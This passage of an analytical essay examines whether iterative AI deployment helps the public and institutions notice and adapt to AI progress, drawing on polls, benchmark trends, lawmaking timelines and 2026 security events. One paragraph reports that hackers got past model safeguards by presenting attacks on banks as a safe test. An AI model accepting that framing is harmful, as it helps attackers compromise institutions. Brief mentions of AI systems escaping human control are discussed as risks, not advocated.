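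These are daily figures, so the share who had tried a reasoning model at least once must have been higher. Even so, on a typical day before GPT-5, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers did not use the models behind most of the recent progress, although they were paying for them. Those people had access to the smaller steps but had not really experienced them. After the launch, 93% of free users still did not use reasoning on a given day, so many of the people who stood to be most impressed by GPT-5 probably did not see it at its best.

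### Whether small steps inform people or hide progress

On one reading, GPT-5 is what Altman asked for in 2024. OpenAI released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody was shocked when GPT-5 arrived. Someone who had worked with o1 and o3 was right to see it as a modest improvement, because they already knew how far AI had come. The improvement was, if anything, slightly smaller than they should have expected. GPT-5 beat o3 by about 3 points on Epoch AI's index 16 weeks after o3's general release, while the trend Epoch AI reports, 14 points a year, would have given about 4.

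The newsletter Obsolete takes the same events as a sign that iterative deployment "may be intrinsically flawed". It argues that ChatGPT and GPT-4, released only a few months apart, gave the media and the public an unrealistic idea of what progress looks like. People now dismiss each ordinary improvement, even as the improvements add up. The largest recent gains have also been in programming and mathematics, where most people can't easily tell a good answer from a brilliant one.

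Neither people who had learned from the intermediate models nor people who had ignored them would have been shocked by GPT-5, so the lack of shock is not evidence for either of these readings. Their conclusions are more useful. Someone who had followed o1 and o3 would have seen GPT-5 as a small step soon after two large ones, and would have expected more to come. New Scientist concluded the opposite in its headline, that progress was slowing, and so did some influential people. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety policy, was struck by how many people in Washington were already asking what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure.

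Sacks had other reasons for his view and might well have written the same thing after a better launch. But the reaction does suggest that small releases prevent shock more reliably than they show people how fast AI is moving. To judge the pace from small releases, people have to remember where the series started and how long ago that was, whereas the change is easy to see after a single large jump.

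Newspapers could make the comparison for their readers, but don't always do it well. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that it made sense for people to focus more on the uses of AI than on abstract ideas like AGI. Brundage complained that the paper had left out the rest of his statement, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly and today's systems were very limited compared with what was coming. The paper later updated the article.

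Developers can also lose track of how much small increases add up to. In the same week as GPT-5, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first such release since GPT-2. It had tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and concluded that the model might "marginally increase" biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models, without substantially advancing the frontier. Obsolete objects that a series of marginal increases can end with a model able to guide someone through starting a pandemic. OpenAI's case for releasing the full GPT-2 had the same weakness, but the stakes were much lower then. Judging each model against a fixed limit, set in advance, rather than against the previous model would avoid this problem.

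The GPT-5 episode partly supports Altman's remedy. Smaller steps seem to work for people who use each new model on demanding tasks. The larger group who kept using GPT-4o had no warning from o1 and o3, and GPT-5 did not surprise them much either.

### A new leader every seven weeks

Since 2024 the industry has in effect followed Altman's suggestion, though probably more because of competition than by design. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 at the top of Epoch's index in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the typical model stayed at the top for about seven weeks, and describes the jumps as more frequent but smaller than those that came with GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about a third in seven weeks. o1 held the longest lead since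 GPT-4's, a little over three months according to Epoch AI.

Most people don't switch chatbots every seven weeks, but even customers who stay with one company now get frequent updates. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Over the next eight and a half months, it released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, about one every nine weeks, which is not far from Fridman's joke.

The leaps that outsiders felt had not become rare by 2026, though they should have if large steps were the main cause. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 12 days after its previous model, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Every, a media company with early access, scored the new model at 91 out of 100 on its own test of senior engineering work, compared with 63 for Opus 4.8. The difference on Epoch's index was less than 3 points. Some users of the forum Hacker News called the improvement incremental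 and suspected that Anthropic had tuned the model to do well on benchmarks.

At least one insider felt the leap too. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describing Fable 5 as the biggest step up he had felt since Opus 4.5 the previous November. Anthropic had released three other versions of Opus in the meantime. Cherny had good reason to praise his employer's product, but if he meant it, progress can feel sudden even to someone who sees every intermediate version. He said that Fable 5 had gone from being a coding agent to a partner in designing the product. This may have been a threshold effect, with the model becoming just good enough for a different part of his work.

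In September, two AI models released two days apart were each hailed as a turning point. After Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, a columnist for Mint saw people on Instagram posting where they had been when it came out, as if it were a historic event. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the same people called that a watershed. By September 6, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most of these models run on, had declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns".

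One columnist's Instagram feed is a small sample, but it illustrates how publicity can make small steps look like large ones. It also suggests that people who greet each release as historic may not track progress any better than people who ignore every release.

The same column describes someone who had clearly noticed, Srijan A, a 29-year-old software developer in Bengaluru. He used to be able to plan with reasonable confidence around a project that needed five engineers for six months. Now, he said, one or two people might be able to do it after two model releases. He had responded by planning over shorter periods, experimenting more and becoming less attached to any technical decision. Frequent releases helped him adjust, but he was also finding it harder to plan six months ahead, which is the kind of planning that gradual release is meant to make possible.

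How much of this progress people notice depends heavily on what they use AI for. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it was a big improvement on long or difficult tasks, but would not be appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for "a thousand household uses". Anthropic recommended Opus 5.5 for most work. Someone who mainly asks for recipes and polite emails could try every new model and reasonably conclude that AI had stopped improving.

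## How public opinion has moved as models improved

People who post about a new model on release day were already following AI. To learn whether everyone else noticed the improvement, pollsters have to ask representative samples the same question year after year. Several have done so since before ChatGPT, so we can compare changes in opinion with changes in capability.

Most of these polls measure worry, which is only loosely connected to preparation. For example, a translator deciding whether to retrain could be very worried without having any idea what models will do in two years.

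### A jump in worry, then three flat years

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked US adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table compares their answers with the highest score any AI model had reached on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the time of each survey.

| Survey dates | More concerned | More excited | Record ECI score |
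|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 18% | – |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 15% | – |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 10% | 126 |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 11% | 130 |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 10% | about 147 |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 9% | at least 162 |

(The 2021 question had slightly different wording, which described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do. The ECI scores here start with GPT-4.)

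Almost all of the rise in concern came in less than eight months. When the December 2022 survey began, ChatGPT had been out for 12 days and was already popular, but concern was only one point higher than a year earlier. By the following August, concern had risen another 14 points, while the share of people with mixed feelings had fallen by 10 points and the share who were mainly excited had fallen by 5.

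If concern tracked capability, it should have kept rising. The first flat year is no evidence against that link, because the record score rose by only 4 points between August 2023 and August 2024. The next two years are harder to explain, because the record rose by more than 30 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while concern rose by one point. That rise is within the 2026 survey's margin of error of 1.8 points, so concern may not have risen at all.

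One possible explanation is that few people were using the better models. Before GPT-5, hardly any of ChatGPT's free users chose reasoning models, so the AI that most people knew had improved much less than the best models had. This explains the 2025 result better than the 2026 one, because GPT-5 had been in ChatGPT for more than ten months by then.

Pew's question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Fox News has measured this, and its *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. The poll had a sample of 1,001 and a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise is probably real if the earlier poll was about as large. Worry therefore seems to have become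 somewhat more intense, even though the balance between worry and excitement hardly moved.

The national total also conceals large movements in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the answers down by age:

| More concerned than excited | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
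| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Every age group became much more concerned between 2022 and 2023. After that, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Concern among the under-30s comes closest to tracking model improvement, having risen by 8 points in each of the last two years. But people of all ages could use the same models, so better models alone cannot explain why concern rose in one group and fell in another.

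### What happened in 2023

Concern rose in other countries too. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023, weighting both samples to match the population. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, including setting an insurance premium, choosing whom to interview for a job, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner.

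Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. With answers scored from 1 to 5, the average fell modestly, from about 2.8 to 2.6. The share who wanted only humans to make the decision rose from 18% to 26%.

ChatGPT had not changed the software that sets insurance premiums. The researchers had also told people to think of AI already in use, such as Siri, facial recognition and Amazon's recommendations. People had apparently become warier of AI in general, including kinds that had changed little. This doesn't fit well with the idea that opinion follows what particular systems can do.

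The people whose views changed most were probably not the heaviest users. By the second survey, 96% of the Swiss sample had heard of ChatGPT, but only 45% had tried it. Baumann and colleagues found that people with university degrees stayed about as accepting of AI, while people with less education became more critical. They didn't compare how the views of users and non-users changed, but at least in Britain, graduates were more likely to use chatbots.

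In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) telephones about 200 people who are not comfortable with digital technology, defined as those who agree with at least three of five statements, such as that they don't tend to use email or that they find smartphones difficult. The 2023 edition of DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* reports that, among those who had heard of AI, the share expecting it to have a negative effect on society rose from 3% in mid-2022 to 38% in the late summer of 2023. That 35-point change is far too large to be chance even in a sample this small, although the two groups may have differed in some way that the survey did not measure. Hardly any of these people can have spent much time with ChatGPT, so they must have got their new opinion from the news or from other people.

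People had plenty of news about AI to draw on. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training stronger systems. In Switzerland, AI's share of news coverage tripled during the AI boom. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an analysis of newspaper headlines that found more stories about AI and a more negative tone after ChatGPT's launch, especially in regional papers.

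Studies of social media suggest that people paid attention to AI before they began to worry about it. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that interest in AI rose dramatically after ChatGPT came out, but the overall sentiment of posts did not change significantly. This agrees with Pew's result from December 2022. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) found that the share of neutral posts about AI and ChatGPT on the Chinese network Weibo fell significantly after the release of GPT-4. Neither group of posters represents the public, and people who stay neutral probably post less.

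All of this counts against part of premise 3, that using a model makes people notice AI better than reading about it does. Many people became worried about AI after using it little or not at all. A defender of iterative deployment can fairly reply that newspapers would have had much less to write about if OpenAI had kept its models private. On that view, releasing the models still made people notice AI, but through news coverage. The public's understanding would then depend heavily on how well journalists describe each model, and the coverage of GPT-5 was not encouraging.

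None of these surveys can separate the effects of ChatGPT, GPT-4, the press coverage and the public warnings, because all four came within a few months. The Swiss surveys were 17 months apart and the British ones a year apart, so they also cannot show when between surveys people changed their minds.

### What people know about AI

People report knowing more about AI than they did in 2022. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) surveyed almost 5,000 adults online in July and August 2024. The share who said they could explain the term "artificial intelligence" at least partly had risen from 57% in 2022 to 66% in 2023 and 71% in 2024. The share who used chatbots for personal purposes at least once a month rose from 34% to 40% between 2023 and 2024.

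DSIT also asked people for one word to describe how they felt about AI. The number who answered "robot" fell from 228 in 2022 to 103 in 2024, while "scary" rose from 292 to 444 and "worried" from 171 to 289. The sample grew by only about 15%, too little to explain these increases. People seem to have come to picture something closer to the AI that exists, and to like it less. Still, people can explain a term without knowing much about the technology. In the same survey, 71% said they knew little or nothing about how developers use data to train AI.

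The British figures for 2023 and 2024 cannot show whether the public became more hopeful about AI, because DSIT changed how it sorted the answers. UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* reported that in 2023, 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 25% expected a negative one. A year later, UKAuthority's *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI* gave the figures as 43% positive and 33% negative. People rated AI's effect from 0 to 10 in both years. In 2023, a rating had to be at least 8 to count as positive and at most 3 to count as negative. In 2024, anything above 5 was positive and anything below 5 was negative. Someone who answered 6 both times would have gone from neutral to positive without changing their mind.

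Later British surveys do not settle how public opinion has moved. DSIT's new survey (2026) first ran between November 2025 and March 2026, so it has no earlier results for comparison. In April 2026, King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) found the public more negative than positive, with many people undecided. In June, 41% of adults told the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) that they did not think AI could have a positive impact on their lives. In a separate question about harms, the most common answer was that AI makes fake news harder to spot.

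People can also feel able to explain AI and still be very wrong about what it is. In late 2024, the Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit, surveyed a representative sample of Americans about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings and experiences. It found that 17% believed such AI already existed, and another 38% were not sure. Whether any AI system is sentient is partly a philosophical question, but the answers suggest that even after two years of ChatGPT, many people had no firm idea of what they were talking to.

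### What people expect

The most useful evidence about foresight comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey it ran between April 20 and May 11, 2026. For a question on METR's time horizons, participants estimated when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. They also predicted the longest horizon at that success rate by the end of 2026. The longest was an hour and a half when the survey opened.

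Together, the answers to these two questions imply a rate of progress. If a group expects a horizon of *h* hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours by a certain year, then

implied doubling time = time from the end of 2026 to that year ÷ log₂(8 ÷ *h*)

The last column below uses the middle of the year that each group named.

| Group | Expected horizon, end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time |
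|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | about 7 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | almost 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | about 15 months |

Recent estimates of the actual doubling time are close to four months. The forecasts are group medians, so the last column does not describe what any one person believes. But the public's forecast for the end of the year nearly matched the experts', while its longer-term forecast was seven years later than theirs.

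METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, while the survey was still running. The model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so it had already reached what the median member of the public expected by the end of December. If horizons kept doubling every four months, a model would reach an eight-hour horizon about five and a half months after Mythos Preview. At the slower average rate since 2019, it would take about nine months.

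The public may be right, since trends can break and the experts also expected progress to slow a great deal. But someone who had followed two years of releases would need a good reason to expect that going from three hours to eight would take more than a decade. It seems more likely that most people don't know how fast the horizon has been growing, or don't think in terms of doublings at all. If so, they know roughly what AI can do now but have a poor idea of what it will be able to do later, and premise 2 depends on people using each model as a guide to the next.

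The Institute also tracked opinions from the summer of 2025 to the spring of 2026. It asked participants to rate how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, by 0.20 to 8.06 among experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The record ECI score rose by more than 10 points in about the same period. Superforecasters apparently raised their ratings in response, but the public hardly reacted.

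On average, the public expects slower progress in AI than experts do, but also a worse outcome. When asked about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years, 42% of the public expected it to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and almost 70% of superforecasters. Higher expectations of AI therefore do not explain why the public is worried, and more accurate expectations would not necessarily make people more or less worried.

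Answers to other questions suggest that the public expects advanced AI much sooner. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* (2023) reported that the median American expected sentient AI within five years, and it found estimates of two to five years for general intelligence and superintelligence. It is hard to see how AI could be far smarter than people around 2028 and still fail at a day's programming until 2037, but different people gave these answers at different times, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Words like "sentient" may also make people think of films, while a question about eight-hour software tasks makes them think about work. Expectations about those tasks matter more to someone planning a career or a budget.

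As one would expect with better models, more Americans now think AI will reduce the number of jobs. In Pew Research Center polls, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%. Of all the results in these polls, this is the best evidence that people have drawn a practical conclusion from recent progress. However, they may instead have drawn it from news about layoffs or from a difficult search for a first job, and Pew didn't ask how many jobs would be lost or how soon.

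### Whether using AI changes people's minds

If personal experience teaches people about AI, users and non-users should have different opinions. They do, but it is hard to tell whether experience is the reason. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a large survey of Americans in which having used a language model was one of the main factors associated with how concerned people were. Other main factors were trust in science, gender and views about how cautious society should be with new technology, and any of these could also influence who tries ChatGPT.

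In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same survey to 1,099 people from nationally representative panels and 1,510 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Among the Prolific users, 64% had had a conversation with an AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. The Prolific users also saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. For example, 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the representative sample.

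That 9-point difference is slightly larger than the change over three years. Among representative samples, support for the ban rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Comparing a representative poll from 2021 with a Prolific poll from 2024 would therefore have suggested that opinion had barely changed.

Experience with AI explains little of the gap between the two samples. People who often read or watched things about AI tended to see it as less of a threat, but people who had more kinds of experience with it, such as talking to a chatbot or discussing AI with family, tended to see it as more of one. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that even people with good personal experiences of AI remain concerned about its effects on society.

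Changes in who uses AI also make it difficult to compare the opinions of users and non-users over time. Suppose 60 out of 100 people are concerned about AI, and none of the 100 ever changes their mind. At first, 20 people use chatbots, all of them unconcerned. Three years later there are 50 users, 15 of them concerned. Concern has risen from 0% to 30% among users and from 75% to 90% among non-users, although it is still 60% overall.

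| | Concerned users | Concerned non-users | Concerned overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0 of 20 (0%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 60% |
| Three years later | 15 of 50 (30%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 60% |

A pollster would find that concern had risen sharply among both users and non-users, even though nobody had become more concerned. The pollster might wrongly conclude that chatbots frighten the people who try them. Only the total across both groups would show that concern had not risen.

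Chatbot use has spread while the share of US adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, that a quarter of all adults used them at least daily, and that the share using ChatGPT had more than doubled since 2023. Suppose that a quarter of adults started using chatbots in that time. If this had made a fifth of them switch to being more concerned than excited, the national figure would have risen by 5 points, but it did not rise. So either use has little effect on this balance, or it pushes different people in opposite directions, or something else cancelled out its effect. The divergence between age groups makes the last two possibilities quite plausible.

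In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use AI at least monthly, yet the share of them who were extremely or very worried had risen by 13 points in two years. That rise is hard to explain if familiarity makes people comfortable. Young adults may have learned the most from iterative deployment, but they also have the most working life ahead of them, so they might have become more worried just from reading about AI and jobs.

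The polls and surveys above only record who uses AI and what they think. An experiment could test whether using AI changes what people think. It would choose people at random, give half of them a current model to use for a month, and then ask everyone what AI can do now and what they expect it to do in two years. These questions would matter more than questions about how people feel about AI, because iterative deployment is supposed to make people better informed.

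### Opinion after the summer of 2026

Pew's latest survey ended in June 2026, before that summer's security incidents involving AI agents and before the heads of AI companies began calling for a slower pace. Two polls from the autumn were taken after both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely, and the typical answer was to slow it down. Most thought that the United States needed AI to compete.

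Three weeks later, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

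Large majorities favored caution well before the events of the summer. In December 2025, 80% of voters in the Fox News poll preferred careful development to rapid development, and Sentience Institute found strong support for slowing AI down as early as 2023. The drop from 80% in the Fox poll to 64% in the AP-NORC poll does not show that people became less cautious, because Fox offered two choices and AP-NORC three. Only a poll that repeats the exact wording of an earlier one could show what changed over the summer.

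Politics also affects the answers. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, although both groups have access to the same chatbots. President Trump, a Republican, was arguing against a slowdown at the time.

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, yet the public's median forecast is that it won't reliably handle a day's programming until 2037. These views are compatible because "too fast" is a judgment about what people want and can cope with. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the pollsters' reporters that his main concern was jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, an idea he could not have learned from a chatbot. He said of AI's direction, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

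## Whether early notice turns into adaptation

Theusch had noticed where AI was heading but saw nothing he could do about it. Premise 4, that people and institutions adapt in time to what they notice, requires someone to fix the software, pass the law or retrain the staff before harm occurs.

### What counts as adaptation

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They describe harm as a chain of five steps: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, this causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation intervenes in the last three steps. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write personalized emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access to secret files.

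| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Make it harder to find the names and contact details of staff |
| Defense | The chance that the use succeeds | Train staff to spot such emails, and let very few people open the files |
| Remedy | The damage if it does succeed | Keep some false documents among the real ones |

Bernardi and colleagues class staged release as a way of controlling how a capability spreads, not as adaptation. A release policy can give people information and time, but they have to do the adapting themselves, and they need money, staff and authority that the developer mostly cannot give them. Adaptation usually takes deliberate effort, though some happens by itself. For example, pedestrian deaths on British roads have fallen partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because pedestrians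 became more careful.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time available for preparation an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly see what a new capability will let criminals or terrorists do, and it ends when the capability is widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

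Toner expects every buffer to end, because a capability that only the richest developers can afford at first soon becomes cheap. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020, and Bernardi and colleagues note that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner compares permanently banning access to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. In that world, inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which made nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable. Even so, nonproliferation took decades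 of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay its end by holding back a capability for a while, and forecasters can bring its start forward by giving clearer warnings. A public release starts the buffer earlier by showing everyone what AI can do, but also ends it earlier by giving the capability to some of the people who would misuse it.

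Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, trail the best closed models by about four months. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. The time available to adapt is longer than this lag if people foresee a capability before a closed model has it, and shorter if the closed model's safeguards fail before an open model catches up.

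Safeguards sometimes fail. Mother Jones cites a report in The Information that hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions across Latin America with help from several companies' models, including Anthropic's. The hackers seem to have bypassed some of the safeguards by presenting the attacks as a safe test. For those institutions, the buffer against that kind of attack ended before any open model caught up with the best closed ones.

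Toner does not claim that buffers will be long enough. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also limits the idea to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### How fast laws, firms and repairs move

If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will double nine times during a three-year legislative process, growing by a factor of 512. If lawmakers started with Claude Opus 4.6 in mind, which could manage tasks that take people about 12 hours, their law would take effect when models could manage tasks of more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The trend may well end before then, but even at the slower average rate since 2019, the horizon would grow almost 50-fold in three years.

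The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, according to the National Law Review, an amending law postponed them to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. At the time of the proposal, GPT-3 was the best-known language model, with a time horizon of a few seconds. By the time the duties were postponed, METR had measured a model at 16 hours or more, several thousand times as long.

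The Act is also one of the better examples of a release changing a law. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers worked on such rules during the negotiations and paid them far more attention after ChatGPT came out. The public and its representatives did respond to what they saw, but the rules only began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch.

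The delay matters most for rules that name particular techniques or capabilities, and for dangers that no existing law covers. The factor of 512 does not measure how outdated a law is. A law against fraud works just as well when the fraudster has a better model, and a duty to test every new model for dangerous abilities does not depend on predicting those abilities.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worried that the first government actions on AI were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. With a doubling time of four months, a one-year lag amounts to eightfold growth.

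He also argued that acting earlier might not have helped much, because in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might become dangerous but much less clear how. A detailed law would probably have required the wrong things. Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policy. He wrote that with a fixed list of requirements, things that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A law is also much harder for Congress to rewrite than a policy is for a company. Anthropic therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures, and waited until 2026 to call for binding tests.

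This argument is a serious problem for premise 4, because it means that early notice can be too vague to act on. It is also convenient for a company that such laws would regulate. By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, considered it weaker than a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

Most firms are not moving fast either, even though they can act without a majority vote. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. A time horizon that doubles every four months quadruples in that time. If the share of firms kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. Using AI is also a loose measure of adaptation, because a firm can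 use a chatbot for its advertisements without having done anything about AI-written phishing emails.

Software repairs are faster on average, but some take much longer. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, reports two studies cited by IBM and the software company Red Hat. In one, organizations took an average of 55 days to fix serious flaws in applications and the interfaces between them. In the other, half of the flaws in third-party components were still unfixed after 358 days.

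| Response | Time taken | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Average repair of a serious flaw in an application | 55 days | 1.4 times |
| Rise in US firms using AI from 18% to 22% | 8 months | 4 times |
| Repair of half the flaws in third-party components | 358 days | about 8 times |
| Postponement of the EU's main high-risk duties | 16 months | 16 times |
| A three-year legislative process | 36 months | 512 times |

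(The last column assumes a doubling every four months.)

One can compare the half-life directly with the length of a buffer. If repairs continue at a steady rate, the share of third-party flaws that organizations fix within a buffer of *d* days is

share fixed = 1 − 2^(−*d* ÷ 358)

The share of these flaws fixed in time is 21% with a four-month buffer and 51% with a 12-month buffer, so it depends on how far open models trail, which is uncertain. People work faster than this in an emergency, as they did in October 2026.

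### What defenders did with their warning

Computer security was probably the fairest test of premise 4 in 2026. Defenders knew from April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, that AI could find and exploit serious flaws by itself, and they could respond without waiting for a new law.

They organized quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* lists five industry projects, announced between May and July, to help the people who maintain open-source software. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a program to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs. The maintainers needed the help. OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption, had gone from around nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable"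 because different researchers kept using the same AI tools to find the same flaws.

By May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had reported that security was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. The security company VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public record of the flaws it had found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the record contained 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 (0.57%) as fixed. Since September, the record had grown by nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

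The true rate of repair is almost certainly higher than 0.57%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some of the findings also don't need fixing. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it is not a neutral judge of how useful Anthropic's findings are. But the security expert Bruce Schneier had noticed the same shortage of fixes in June, and complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to understand why.

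The work on flaws in PHP, a programming language that around 70% of websites reportedly use, is an example of people concentrating on one problem. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known about an underlying weakness since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools at the Foundation's request. By August 11 it had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find an attack that could take over a server without a password. Over the next two months, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers led the repair, and companies such as Cloudflare and Wiz prepared protections for their customers.

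On the last day, the maintainers gave 18 hours' notice of the patch so that people would be ready to install it, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. Someone then accidentally released a video of the attack, which was enough for others to work out the flaw with AI's help, and a security company published its own fix six hours early. Governments told organizations to disconnect affected systems, and several European government websites went offline. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports a claim by Cloudflare's chief executive that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it.

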